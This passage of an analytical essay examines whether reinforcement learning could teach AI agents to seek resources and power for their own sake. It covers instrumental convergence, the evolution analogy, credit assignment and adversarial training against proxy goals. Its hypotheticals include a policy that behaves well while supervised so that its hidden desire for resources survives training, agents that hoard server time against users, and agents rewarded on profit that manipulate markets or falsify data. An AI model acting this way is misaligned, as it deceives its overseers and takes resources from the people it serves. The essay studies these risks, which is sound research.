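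If booking surplus hours doesn't lower the score, training still doesn't directly encourage it. Useless bookings come before high and low scores equally often, so over many episodes the REINFORCE updates for them roughly cancel out. The agent could still learn to book surplus hours, because the network may use the same computations for useful and useless bookings. An update that makes the agent book more hours for a job that is short of time may also make it book more for a job that already has enough. The fourth step depends on this spillover, and we can't determine its size from the reward function alone.

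The tendency to acquire resources can only be so general. Money, a password and a meeting room can't stand in for one another, so an agent trained on varied jobs has to learn which kind of resource each job calls for. Training puts less pressure on it to get the amount right, because although taking too little often ruins a job, taking too much often wastes only a little.

For the same reason, a sensible agent will often have resources left over. If it doesn't know how many hours a job will need, the best booking is the x that satisfies

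P(n ≤ x) = b / (b + c)

If booking an hour too few is nine times as bad as booking an hour too many, the agent should book enough time for 90% of jobs, and will have time to spare in most of them. This is ordinary caution, which the laboratory would want. A better test is to tell the agent exactly how long the job will take. An agent that cares only about finishing the job should then drop its safety margin. If the agent still books extra hours, although it understands the information and can't use those hours for anything else, that is some evidence of a more general tendency to acquire resources, or at least of a habit.

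*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, counts actions as power-seeking if they mainly aim to increase an agent's control, influence or resources beyond what it needs for short-term survival. An attack by an agent that already has plenty counts as power-seeking, while an attack to get the minimum needed to stay alive counts as self-preservation. The definition is useful because observers can apply it to a record of the agents' actions. But because its threshold is short-term survival, it could also count sensible saving for next month as power-seeking.

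Some sceptics doubt that wanting resources as a means differs much from wanting them for their own sake. No agent can work out every step afresh from its final goal. It needs rules such as "keep something in reserve", and it will often follow them without a particular use in mind, as people insure their houses without picturing a particular fire. On this view, we should expect a capable agent to have a habit of acquiring resources, and calling that habit intrinsic adds nothing.

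It does add something when developers try to correct the agent.

If the agent hoards server time because it expects to need it, it should stop once it has accurate information about its workload. But an agent that values server time for its own sake will keep hoarding despite that information, and may compete with its users for the machines.

### Useful in training and useful afterwards

An agent could also seek resources without learning to value them for their own sake. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

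Instrumental convergence is easy to confuse with the six-step argument, but it concerns what would help an agent after training, whatever its final goal, rather than what helped agents score well in training. The six-step argument doesn't require the finished agent to reason about what would be useful, because training has already built in the tendency. Under instrumental convergence, the agent must work out what is useful, but training need never have rewarded the behaviour. For example, an agent that had never faced a threat of shutdown might still infer that shutdown would stop it achieving its goal. Training can also reward behaviour that instrumental convergence wouldn't predict: passing automated software tests could earn reward in thousands of episodes and be of little use to most goals in the outside world.

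Resources help an agent earn reward on many training tasks, and they also help it pursue many goals in deployment. Ngo and colleagues say that this is no coincidence, since whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful in deployment for much the same reasons. An agent may seek money because it learned to like money in training, or because money serves some other unwanted goal. A developer could remove one of these causes and leave the other.

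Several researchers have proved theorems about when power is useful to agents with many different goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, warns that the idea may have limited predictive use because an agent's options can't always be ranked. We also can't tell from these theorems what a network will learn to value during training.

### Why the tendency may be hard to train away

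Developers could try to remove a goal of acquiring resources by adding distinguishing situations to training, in which an agent that wants resources scores worse than one that wants to do its job. This is easy for the delivery robot, because developers only need to light a lamp in the wrong house. It is harder to build a situation in which having more information or money makes an agent do worse.

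There is a mathematical reason for this. If A is the set of things an agent can already do, B is the set of things that extra resources would let it do, and V is the value of the result, then

max over A ∪ B of V ≥ max over A of V

The agent can always ignore the options that extra resources give it, so having those resources can't lower the best result it could achieve. But this applies only once the agent has the resources, and it has to spend time, money or goodwill to get them.

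Developers can use those costs by charging for server time, deducting points for unused purchases, or hiding a quick solution next to a slow but tempting search for more information. They can also forbid some acquisitions and penalise the agent for making them. So the fifth step is weak for resources that are easy to meter, such as server hours or a purchasing budget. It is stronger for information, which is often free to read and only occasionally misleading.

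Developers also may not know which unwanted goals an agent is forming, and therefore which situations to build in training. Nor can they easily stage the opportunities that worry people most. They can offer an agent an extra hour on a server, but they would struggle to convince a capable agent that it was being offered control of a large company or a national power grid.

Ngo and colleagues argue that penalties may also encourage subtler power-seeking, because supervisors punish only the instances they notice and power-seeking often produces useful results. An early draft of their paper considers a policy that understands its own training. If the policy wanted as many resources as possible today, it would misbehave in obvious ways and supervisors would penalise it. A more patient desire for resources might lead it to behave well for now, so training would be less likely to remove that desire.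 This requires a good deal of planning, unlike the simpler case of an agent that overbooks servers.

### The comparison with evolution

People often support the argument by comparing training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves, either through an organism's own offspring or through relatives it helped. Biologists call an organism's success at this its inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced people who want food, sex, safety and the good opinion of others, all of which usually went along with fitness in the past, rather than people who try to maximise fitness itself. Many people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

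*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims. The modest one is that humans don't literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly give it up for other things they value. The more controversial one is that if an AI system's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The modest claim seems plainly true. It shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want others, but it doesn't establish how bad the results will be.

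The forum user dx26, in *dx26's Shortform*, is more optimistic about the results. People in modern societies live in conditions very different from their ancestors', yet they still want to eat, stay alive, find partners and have children, although the desire for children has weakened. By this account, the evolved proxies still do a fairly good job of keeping the species going. Whether that is reassuring depends on how far we could let an agent's behavior depart from what we intended. A species can survive while many of its members have no children, but a company would not be happy with an agent that served customers only when doing so suited the agent's other goals.

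Other critics object that evolution never had a goal, so humans can't have departed from it. They see fitness as only a measure of how selection acts. One reply in the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks* is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, has no goals either and only performs the optimisation. That seems a fair answer, since the comparison needs only a selection process and a result that differs from what the process selected for.

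The differences in mechanism do more damage to the analogy with evolution. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then learns from its own experience for decades, so selection provides very little feedback on any particular decision. A training algorithm changes the network itself and can do so in response to a single episode. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want before its reinforcement learning begins. Finally, people who grow up in a modern city learn from modern rewards, so their adult behaviour isn't simply ancestral behaviour in a new place.

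A commenter in the same discussion suggests a closer comparison, between the brain's reward system and the values a person learns during life. Brains and language models both learn by prediction and reinforcement, through small local changes. The commenter thinks this comparison leads to different conclusions from the evolutionary one, and that experiments on language models would be even more relevant.

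### People who come to want money for itself

People can also learn within their lifetimes to want a means as an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet some people come to want money for itself. Their desire to have it can be stronger than their desire to use it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade.

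Money, power and fame each help people get many of the other things they want, and Mill thought the mind comes to associate them with all of those things. In his view, this association made the desire for power or fame for its own sake so intense. The claim that training on many tasks could teach an agent to value resources is similar, since in both cases the desire comes from a link with many kinds of success.

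Mill's evidence was observation of himself and others, and he claimed only that money becomes an end "in many cases". Most people who have spent their lives earning and spending money still want it mainly for what it buys. His explanation also involves pleasure, because the person who loves money is happy to possess it and unhappy to lose it. We can't assume that anything in a trained network plays the same part.

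Mill's account also gives some reason for hope, because he thought people come to love virtue in the same way. They first value it because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and later they value it for itself. He noted that love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, while love of virtue makes a person beneficial to them. If training can turn a useful means into a final goal, it might do this with honesty or care for the user, provided that these reliably lead to reward. The result would depend on which means the training tasks reward most consistently.

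Mill also separated desire from habit, since people may keep doing something after they stop desiring it. An agent that books servers it doesn't use might want them for their own sake, as the miser wants money, or it might be acting from habit, like someone who still sets the table for a child who has left home. The agent is likely to look for new ways of getting servers when the old ones fail only if it wants them.

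### How strong the tendency would have to be

An agent can want resources without being dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents will actually pursue those things. The third is that many agents will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Each claim is much stronger than the one before it. Thorstad writes that he would find money useful for many purposes, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

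Thorstad aims this objection at instrumental convergence, but it applies equally to an agent that has learned to value resources for themselves. All six steps could be correct, and the resulting agent might still do nothing worse than waste some server time. It would cause a catastrophe only if it valued resources strongly enough to override whatever else it had learned to value.

Ngo and colleagues accept that a policy may learn several goals and that the good ones might prevent serious misbehaviour, but they worry that the good goals will have loopholes. Suppose a policy wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can think of very many ways to make money, some will probably count as honest by its standard and dishonest by ours, and a more inventive agent will find more of them. This is a good reason not to rely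 on a rough match between an agent's scruples and our own. The argument is weaker for an agent whose desire for money is limited, because such an agent has little reason to look for loopholes.

Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will make mistakes like the maze agent's. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests. This shows that the model can identify the intended goal, which training could then strengthen instead of key collecting. It doesn't show what an agent would do after long training on tasks that reward acquisition, since an agent might know the intended goal and still pursue another.

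### Two predictions

If the argument for intrinsic power-seeking is right, developers will find it easier to steer AI agents towards seeking power than towards other goals, and agents will seek power in situations unlike those in training, but in ways that don't seem part of a larger plan to gain it.

A similar argument applies to flattery. Human raters tend to approve of answers that agree with them on all sorts of subjects, so training could strengthen agreement in general. Ngo and colleagues cite studies which found that language models trained on human feedback tend to match the views their users state, whether or not those views are true. This makes it more believable that a behaviour rewarded in many settings will spread. But the raters may have rewarded the flattery itself, which would be reward misspecification, whereas the argument about resources is supposed to hold even when every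 reward is correct.

Researchers could test the prediction about steering by measuring how much prompting or extra training it takes to make an agent accumulate power, and how much it takes to make the same agent pursue another goal, such as saving time or keeping tidy records. If steering it towards power took just as much, that would count against the prediction. If it took less, the result would still be hard to interpret, because gaining power is a good way to carry out many instructions and language models are trained on a lot of text about people who seek it. A more informative test would compare the same model before and after training on tasks that reward acquiring resources. If the argument is right, this training should make the model easier to steer towards power.

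The prediction about unplanned power-seeking would fail if agents in unfamiliar situations left useless resources alone, or if they gathered resources only as part of recognisable plans, which would suggest that they wanted them as a means to something else. Sceptics reply that a flexible agent with sensible habits would satisfy both predictions anyway, because it would be easy to steer towards power and would keep reserves without being able to say what they were for.

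An experiment that separates these explanations would have to remove every good reason for keeping a reserve. Researchers could tell the agent that no more work is coming, make sure it understands this, and charge a small fee for anything it holds. They could also offer kinds of resources it never encountered in training, since a habit of booking servers shouldn't lead an agent to collect building passes. Finally, they could train two agents on the same jobs, supplying one with everything it needed and requiring the other to obtain those resources itself. If both then took the same number of useless resources, rewarded acquisition in training would not be the cause.

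## Whether more varied training removes proxies or selects general ones

Varying the training tasks can stop a system learning proxies that work in only a few places, but it does much less about those that work nearly everywhere. If the delivery robot had practised in a thousand towns, most of them with no helpful lamp, it would soon have lost reward by heading for lit windows. But every town would have had charging points, and the robot would have done better in all of them by staying well charged. Varied training may even make a system more likely to learn a general proxy like this, because it removes the narrower ones the system might have learned instead.

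### Breaking accidental links

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so the agent may learn either goal. If the developers paint some doors blue and add a few other red objects, an agent that goes for red things will lose reward. Varying the size and position of the doors would rule out other proxies in the same way. Variety is an attractive remedy mainly because the developers don't need to know which proxy the agent was forming.

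Ngo and colleagues accept that a wider range of tasks would remove many such accidental links, but they worry about those that remain, such as the link between reward and resources.

Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation becomes rarer and more limited as systems grow more capable and encounter a broader range of environments, much as it does in humans. He thinks the maze agent's mistake with keys is much less likely in a system that has learned to reproduce text from nearly all areas of human knowledge. He grants that some misgeneralisation will remain, but expects it to be small. He adds that no known case comes close to the degree of misgeneralisation a catastrophe would require, and that many of the known cases involve very simple systems.

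This argument confuses the breadth of a language model's training text with the breadth of its reinforcement learning tasks. Most of the variety in its training comes from the text it learns to predict before it is rewarded for completing tasks. The reinforcement learning that follows may be much narrower, and varied text does not remove a link between reward and resources in the tasks themselves. At most, the text gives the model an idea of the intended goal, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen instead of the pursuit of resources.

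The comparison with humans supports both sides. Someone who has worked in ten offices has probably dropped the habits that suited only one of them, but they still want money, which was useful in all ten.

### Ten kinds of task

In another invented example, a company trains an office agent on ten kinds of task. One is booking train tickets on a website that happened to show the right ticket in green in every training episode. Obtaining extra money, information or access helps the agent with that task and eight others, such as hiring a hall or ordering supplies, but not with the tenth, proofreading. The developers score all ten correctly, giving a reward of 1 when the agent does the job as the user asked.

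Suppose an agent that only gathers resources earns 0.6 in each of the nine tasks where resources help, because gathering gets it partway, and nothing in proofreading. An agent that goes for whatever is green earns nothing outside ticket booking. The developers later add an eleventh kind of task, organising events on a charity's budget. In this task, an agent loses 0.5 if it keeps money or bookings the event doesn't need, and an agent that only gathers earns nothing. The average rewards are then as follows.

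| Learned goal | Tickets only | Five kinds, including tickets but not proofreading | All ten kinds | All ten and the charity events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever is green | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Gather resources and do nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Finish the job and hoard whatever is on offer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Do what the user asked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four extra kinds of task are enough to rule out the green ticket as a goal. Gathering resources was never a serious candidate on its own, since it leaves jobs undone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that predicts a system's motives by asking which ones training would strengthen, makes this point about programming tasks, where a motive to gather resources contributes to reward but has to combine with other motives to earn the maximum.

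Training on all ten kinds of task doesn't remove the combination of finishing the job and hoarding resources. Resources are useless in proofreading, but an agent that corrects every comma and also saves a stray password still gets full marks. To remove the hoarding, the developers need tasks in which it lowers the score, and only the charity events meet that condition.

Now suppose the company adds another 89 kinds of task, none of which penalises hoarding. Training is about nine times as varied as before, but the hoarder's average has risen from 0.95 to 0.995. If hoarding costs an amount c in a share q of the episodes, the average shortfall is

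q × c

and every harmless task the company adds makes q smaller. If luck makes individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 240 episodes of each policy for the difference to equal its standard error when there are eleven kinds of task. With a hundred kinds, it takes about 20,000. The number of tasks therefore matters less than the share of training in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different scores.

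These averages don't account for a network responding to the charity events in particular. That could make it learn faster, but it might learn only "don't hoard on charity jobs" and go on hoarding elsewhere. Training can prevent this only if hoarding hurts performance in many kinds of task and for different reasons. Varying the situations where hoarding hurts performance helps much more than varying the rest.

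### When distinguishing situations are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how large that share has to be. They treat training and deployment as two mixtures of game levels. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximizes the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. A fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. In all the other levels, maximizing the proxy also earns the best true reward. They call the change between the mixtures a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, and it is most dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

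Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. No real training run reaches it exactly, so suppose that training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1. The paper's first theorem is that if

α ≤ ε

then one of the policies on which training may stop pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best true reward there by more than βC. The proof is short. A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its training average is at most α below the best. If α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem leaves out inductive biases, so it establishes that training could accept such a policy, not that it would find one.

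The paper's proposed remedy relies on regret, the difference between the best reward anyone could earn in a level and the reward the policy earns there:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in level θ. Training now tries to minimize the policy's worst regret, while a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where regret is high. If the agent follows the proxy, the adversary will tend to find levels where this is a mistake and train the agent on them.

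According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its true reward is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of the available levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst regret is zero. The policy's regret is then at most ε on each of these levels, whatever mix of them appears in deployment. The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level.

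The group also tried having the adversary search for levels in which the agent earns little reward, but the adversary filled its store with impossible levels. In one game, walls cut the agent off from its target in around 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, and the agents learned to play badly even in ordinary levels. Searching for high regret avoids this problem because no agent could do better in an impossible level, so the regret there is zero.

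The main experiments used three maze games in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is the version of keys and chests described earlier. The group varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and for comparison also trained agents with no such levels and with only such levels. It then tested the agents on levels that separate the two goals.

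The share of training levels that must distinguish the proxy from the intended goal varies by task. When training sampled levels at random, agents pursued the proxy until these levels made up about 10% of training in the corner game and in keys and chests, but only about 1% in the dish game. In earlier work, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun after moving the coin in 2% of levels.

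The threshold depends partly on how easy the proxy is to learn. In the dish game, the agent's input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once. When the input included each position once, even random sampling was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing situations. A developer deciding how many distinguishing situations to include would therefore need to know how much the network favours the proxy, which is hard to find out in advance.

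Longer training partly made up for the rarity of distinguishing levels. When one level in a thousand was distinguishing, random sampling in the dish game gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match the results of most adversarial methods after 200 million.

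Those methods came in two main forms. One stored high-regret levels and replayed them, while the other, called ACCEL, also edited them slightly to produce similar ones. In the corner game, every adversarial method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible reward, was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

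The weaker methods stopped working when distinguishing levels were very rare, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never come across. In the corner game, some policies also failed to fetch the cheese from particular places, although they fetched it from others.

The worst failure was in keys and chests. Without the exact calculation, the program estimated the best possible reward in each level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely scores well there by luck. The estimate was therefore too low and the regret looked small, so the adversary rarely chose the levels that would have helped. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling. This game most resembles the worry about resources, and in most real jobs nobody can calculate the best possible result exactly.

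ACCEL could succeed even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. This required someone to supply an editing tool that could move the cheese. Designers don't have to list the proxies, but the set of possible levels must include some in which the proxy fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the reward were wrong there, the adversary would calculate regret from the wrong scores and might train the agent in the wrong behaviour.

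### Many small habits or one general motive

The office agent might have none of the four goals in the table. It could earn full reward with ten separate habits, one for each kind of task. That would be less worrying than a general goal, since office habits don't obviously combine into a goal that applies outside the office.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to expect that varied training won't leave an agent like this. Suppose the agent meets an eleventh kind of task, for which it has no habit, but understands which actions would earn a high reward. A general motive can pick out those actions immediately, and training then strengthens the computations that picked them. This repeats in each new environment, so a general motive keeps gaining influence, while a narrow habit gains influence only in its own task. The essay compares this to language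 models, which learn general patterns more than they memorise particular texts, because a pattern that helps to predict many texts receives many more updates than one that helps with a single text.

The essay also raises the main objection, that training may contain many tasks but few kinds of incentive. Thousands of programming problems might all use the same automated tests and the same model to grade style. An agent that wanted only to pass tests and please the grader could then earn nearly all the available reward, and nothing would push it towards a more general goal. On this view, we should measure variety by the number of different ways developers score the agent, rather than by the number of tasks.

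If the argument is right, more varied training favours general motives of every sort, including good ones. "Do what the user asked" is as general as anything an agent could learn, and with correct scoring it earns full reward everywhere. But according to the essay, training works against this motive when disobeying instructions sometimes earns more. Seeking reward itself is another general motive that training could favour. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to emerge. In the model, such reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability raises the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. It is not yet known whether real training behaves this way.

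The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provide some evidence about how credit moves to features that tasks share. Some of these agents trained first on one target and then on another. When the targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents valued that feature more than if only the second target had it, and they valued the second target's other feature much less.

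A simplified version of the paper's model shows why. Suppose an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's colour and shape, and that training raises both equally until the sum reaches a fixed level, V. Training on a red cross, starting from zero, gives

red = V/2, cross = V/2

The agent then trains on a red diamond. It already values this object at V/2 because it is red, so training has only another V/2 to add, and splits it between the two features:

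red = 3V/4, diamond = V/4

If the first target had been a black cross, red and diamond would each have ended at V/2. Red, the shared feature, received credit that would otherwise have gone to the diamond.

Training could reinforce seeking resources in the same way, because resources are useful in nine of the ten kinds of office task. But doing what the user asked is useful in all ten, so training could just as well reinforce that instead. The model can't predict which would be easier for a network to learn.

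The cross still has a value of V/2 after the second stage, because it was absent during training on the red diamond. The real agents behaved similarly, and those that had trained on more features went on to pursue more kinds of object. Adding tasks in which an old proxy is merely absent may therefore leave that proxy in place, and may even lead the agent to pursue other features as well. These agents trained on their targets one after another, though, and an agent that trains on a mixture of tasks might behave differently. But order doesn't seem to matter much even for these agents, since a version of the paper's model that ignored it predicted their choices almost as well.

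### Variety and learned planning

Variety may also affect whether a system plans at all. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training need not produce anything more sophisticated. Chess has too many positions for a few simple rules to cover, and the strongest programs search through possible moves during the game. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is advantageous wherever tasks are diverse and branch in many directions. A system that searches needs to find a good action only for its current situation, instead of storing rules in advance for every situation.

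They illustrate this with a toy model. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do a total amount P of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Producing a system that can do x bits of its own search in each situation uses up f(x) of this total. The rest goes into tuning stored rules, and training has to spread it over all N situations. The optimisation that benefits each situation is then

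(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training will find the x that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose P is 100 bits and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best x is 0.5, and tuning supplies almost all of the optimization. With ten situations, the best x is 5, and tuning adds another 7.5 bits. With twenty, the best x is 10, and producing the ability to search uses the whole budget, leaving nothing for stored rules.

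Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Real tasks usually have a lot in common, so a rule tuned for one often helps with another, which weakens the case for search. Search also takes computing time whenever the system runs. And because training changes a network gradually, it may never produce a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Still, the Sokoban networks, which face a new puzzle in every level, did learn to plan.

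Even narrow training might teach a system to plan. If a maze is long and complicated enough, a list of every turn takes more space to store than a general method for finding routes, so a training process that favours compact solutions might produce the general method even when trained on a single maze.

A system that plans can pursue the user's wishes as easily as a proxy. But a proxy that survives training matters more in such a system, because the system can find new means when its usual ones fail. More varied training may therefore leave fewer unwanted goals but make each of them more dangerous.

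Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid this by training many separate systems on restricted tasks, which together might do what one general system would. Such systems would probably learn more silly proxies, like the green ticket, because nothing in their training would separate the proxy from the goal. But they would be less likely to pursue those proxies resourcefully. This trade-off seems good when somebody checks the work, but worse when a wrong ticket is expensive.

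### Vague objectives

"Run the company well" is broad in a different sense, because many courses of action could satisfy it. A developer could train an agent on a million different errands, each with a single correct result, or on one large job that nobody has defined precisely.

An open-ended objective leaves the agent more to infer. An agent trained to run a company well, for example, has to decide how much weight to give this year's profit, the staff, the customers and the company's prospects in ten years. Many weightings would fit any given training record, and developers can correct only the ones that affect a score.

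The scores are also likely to be rough. A program can check that a parcel is at number 12, but to score a company, developers will probably rely on profits, growth or customer ratings. In hypothetical examples from Ngo and colleagues, an agent rewarded for making money on the stock market might manipulate the market illegally, one rewarded for new scientific findings might falsify data, and one rewarded for widely used software might design addictive interfaces.

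Varied training offers little protection against reward misspecification if the same fault recurs across many tasks. Ngo and colleagues argue that training will then reinforce a goal that matches the fault. For example, an agent trained to run a hundred different companies, and scored on profit at each, would mainly learn to make profits.

Openness also makes it harder to recognise distinguishing situations. If an agent running a company keeps a large cash reserve, it may be hoarding or being prudent, and even an experienced accountant might not be sure which. The developers can't calculate the agent's regret, because they don't know what the best manager would have achieved. ACCEL failed for the same reason in keys and chests, which is a much smaller task.

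Precise objectives also have drawbacks, because an agent that has only followed exact instructions has had little practice at working out what people mean or asking them. Open-ended tasks could teach it to do both, if the people scoring it reward sensible questions as well as finished work.

Developers can also score parts of an open task separately. Even if nobody can tell whether an agent ran a company as well as possible, developers can easily check whether it stayed within its budget, closed the accounts it no longer needed and returned unspent money.

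## Why delayed reward gives intermediate results a value of their own

Suppose an agent runs a company for a year, makes thousands of decisions, and receives a single score at the end. The agent can't tell from the score which decisions mattered. Good profits could be due to a contract it signed in March or to a rival's bad luck in November. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to the result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and adds that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell lucky results from those that good decisions caused.

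When reward is delayed, many training methods estimate how promising each intermediate situation is. Having money in the bank then counts as progress, even though the reward depends only on the final result. If an agent can come to want money for its own sake, these estimates might be one cause.

### How value spreads backwards

The total that an agent tries to maximise is usually a discounted return, which gives less weight to later rewards:

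G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, when it is ten steps away. At five hundred steps it is worth about 0.007, so an agent maximising this return would choose a reward of 0.01 now instead. With a discount of 0.999, which the keys-and-chests agents used, a reward of 1 five hundred steps away is still worth about 0.61. A developer can therefore make an agent give more weight to distant results by raising γ, but the return then depends on more of the chance events along the way.

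The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there, given how it currently behaves. Since nobody knows this number at the start, the training algorithm has to learn it. The temporal-difference update does so by comparing each estimate with the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received on the way there, and α sets how much the estimate changes. If the next state looks better than expected, the estimate for the current state goes up, so the algorithm can learn before the task ends.

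In a longer version of the delivery robot's task, it leaves the depot, stops to charge its battery, reaches the right doorstep and earns 1. All the estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. After the first delivery, only the doorstep has a value above zero, 0.5. After the second, the charged battery has a value of about 0.25, because it led to the doorstep. After the third, leaving the depot has a value of about 0.12. With enough deliveries, the estimates approach 1 for the doorstep, 0.99 for the charged battery and 0.98 for leaving the depot.

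The estimates affect behaviour through the expression in square brackets. In an agent with a critic, like the one in CoinRun, this expression can replace the (R − b) of REINFORCE. Training then immediately strengthens an action that takes the robot from a flat battery to a charged one, long before the parcel arrives. These estimates would serve no purpose in a single-step task. The longer the wait for reward, the more the policy learns from estimates instead of from the reward.

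### When an estimate acts like a final goal

A value estimate is a prediction, so it should change when the facts change. If the company fits the robot with a power cable, a charged battery no longer helps with deliveries, and further training should remove the difference in value between a charged battery and a flat one. A robot that had a charged battery as a final goal would still want one, because that goal doesn't depend on deliveries.

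The estimated value can be corrected quickly. Suppose a charging point used to lead to deliveries but now leads to no reward. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each visit reduces its estimated value by a tenth, so after 22 visits about 10% of the original value is left.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists make a similar distinction between primary and secondary rewards. Animals evolved to find primary rewards, such as food, rewarding. They learn to associate secondary rewards with primary ones, and a secondary reward loses its effect if the two stop occurring together. Exploration is probably a primary reward, because animals will keep working for the chance to explore even when it isn't paired with another primary reward, and children start exploring very soon after birth. In reinforcement learning, the reward function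 corresponds to primary reward and the value estimates to secondary reward.

So an estimate can act like a final goal only if something stops it from being corrected. The simplest way this happens is that training ends. Developers often freeze a network's weights before releasing it, and an estimate that was right in training then stays the same when the world changes.

Fixed weights would do no harm if the estimate allowed for the change. If an algorithm kept a table with a separate entry for every state, the entry for "ten keys and no chests" would fall to zero once the agent had some experience of that state. But a neural network shares what it learns between states. If holding keys went along with high returns throughout training, the network may raise its estimate whenever the agent holds keys. Only experience of useless keys would correct this, and the agents in keys and chests had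 very little such experience.

The estimate also has to influence what the policy learns, because developers can discard the critic after training. The policy then keeps only the preferences it learned while the estimates were guiding it.

A mistaken estimate can also create such a preference. If the estimate for states with spare cash is 0.05 too high, the expression in brackets is also about 0.05 too high whenever the agent gets cash it doesn't need. This strengthens the action that got the cash. When the cash later fails to help, the expression is too low by the same amount, but this weakens the action the agent is choosing by then. Any other action at that moment would have led to the same disappointment, so the agent learns little from it. The agent keeps learning to acquire cash until the estimate itself improves. Algorithms that look several steps ahead before they update reduce this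 error.

All this might still produce only a habit of picking up cash rather than a final goal. Which one a policy learns depends on how the network generalises, and the mathematics of value estimation doesn't settle that. The fourth step of the argument about resources also depends on how the network generalises.

### Credit in language-model agents

Many language-model agents learn without a separate value estimate. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), training one at the scale of a language model is expensive, and it is especially hard when rewards are rare. A common alternative is GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. GRPO gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit, even if the action was pointless.

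Over enough attempts, the credit for pointless actions averages out, but this happens more slowly on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, reports that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. It calls credit assignment and the scoring of individual steps the field's central technical problem.

Researchers have proposed several ways to find the steps that mattered. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) refines the estimated value of each step after the attempt is over, using the language model itself as the critic. *GraphHCA* measures an action's credit with a ratio:

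P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

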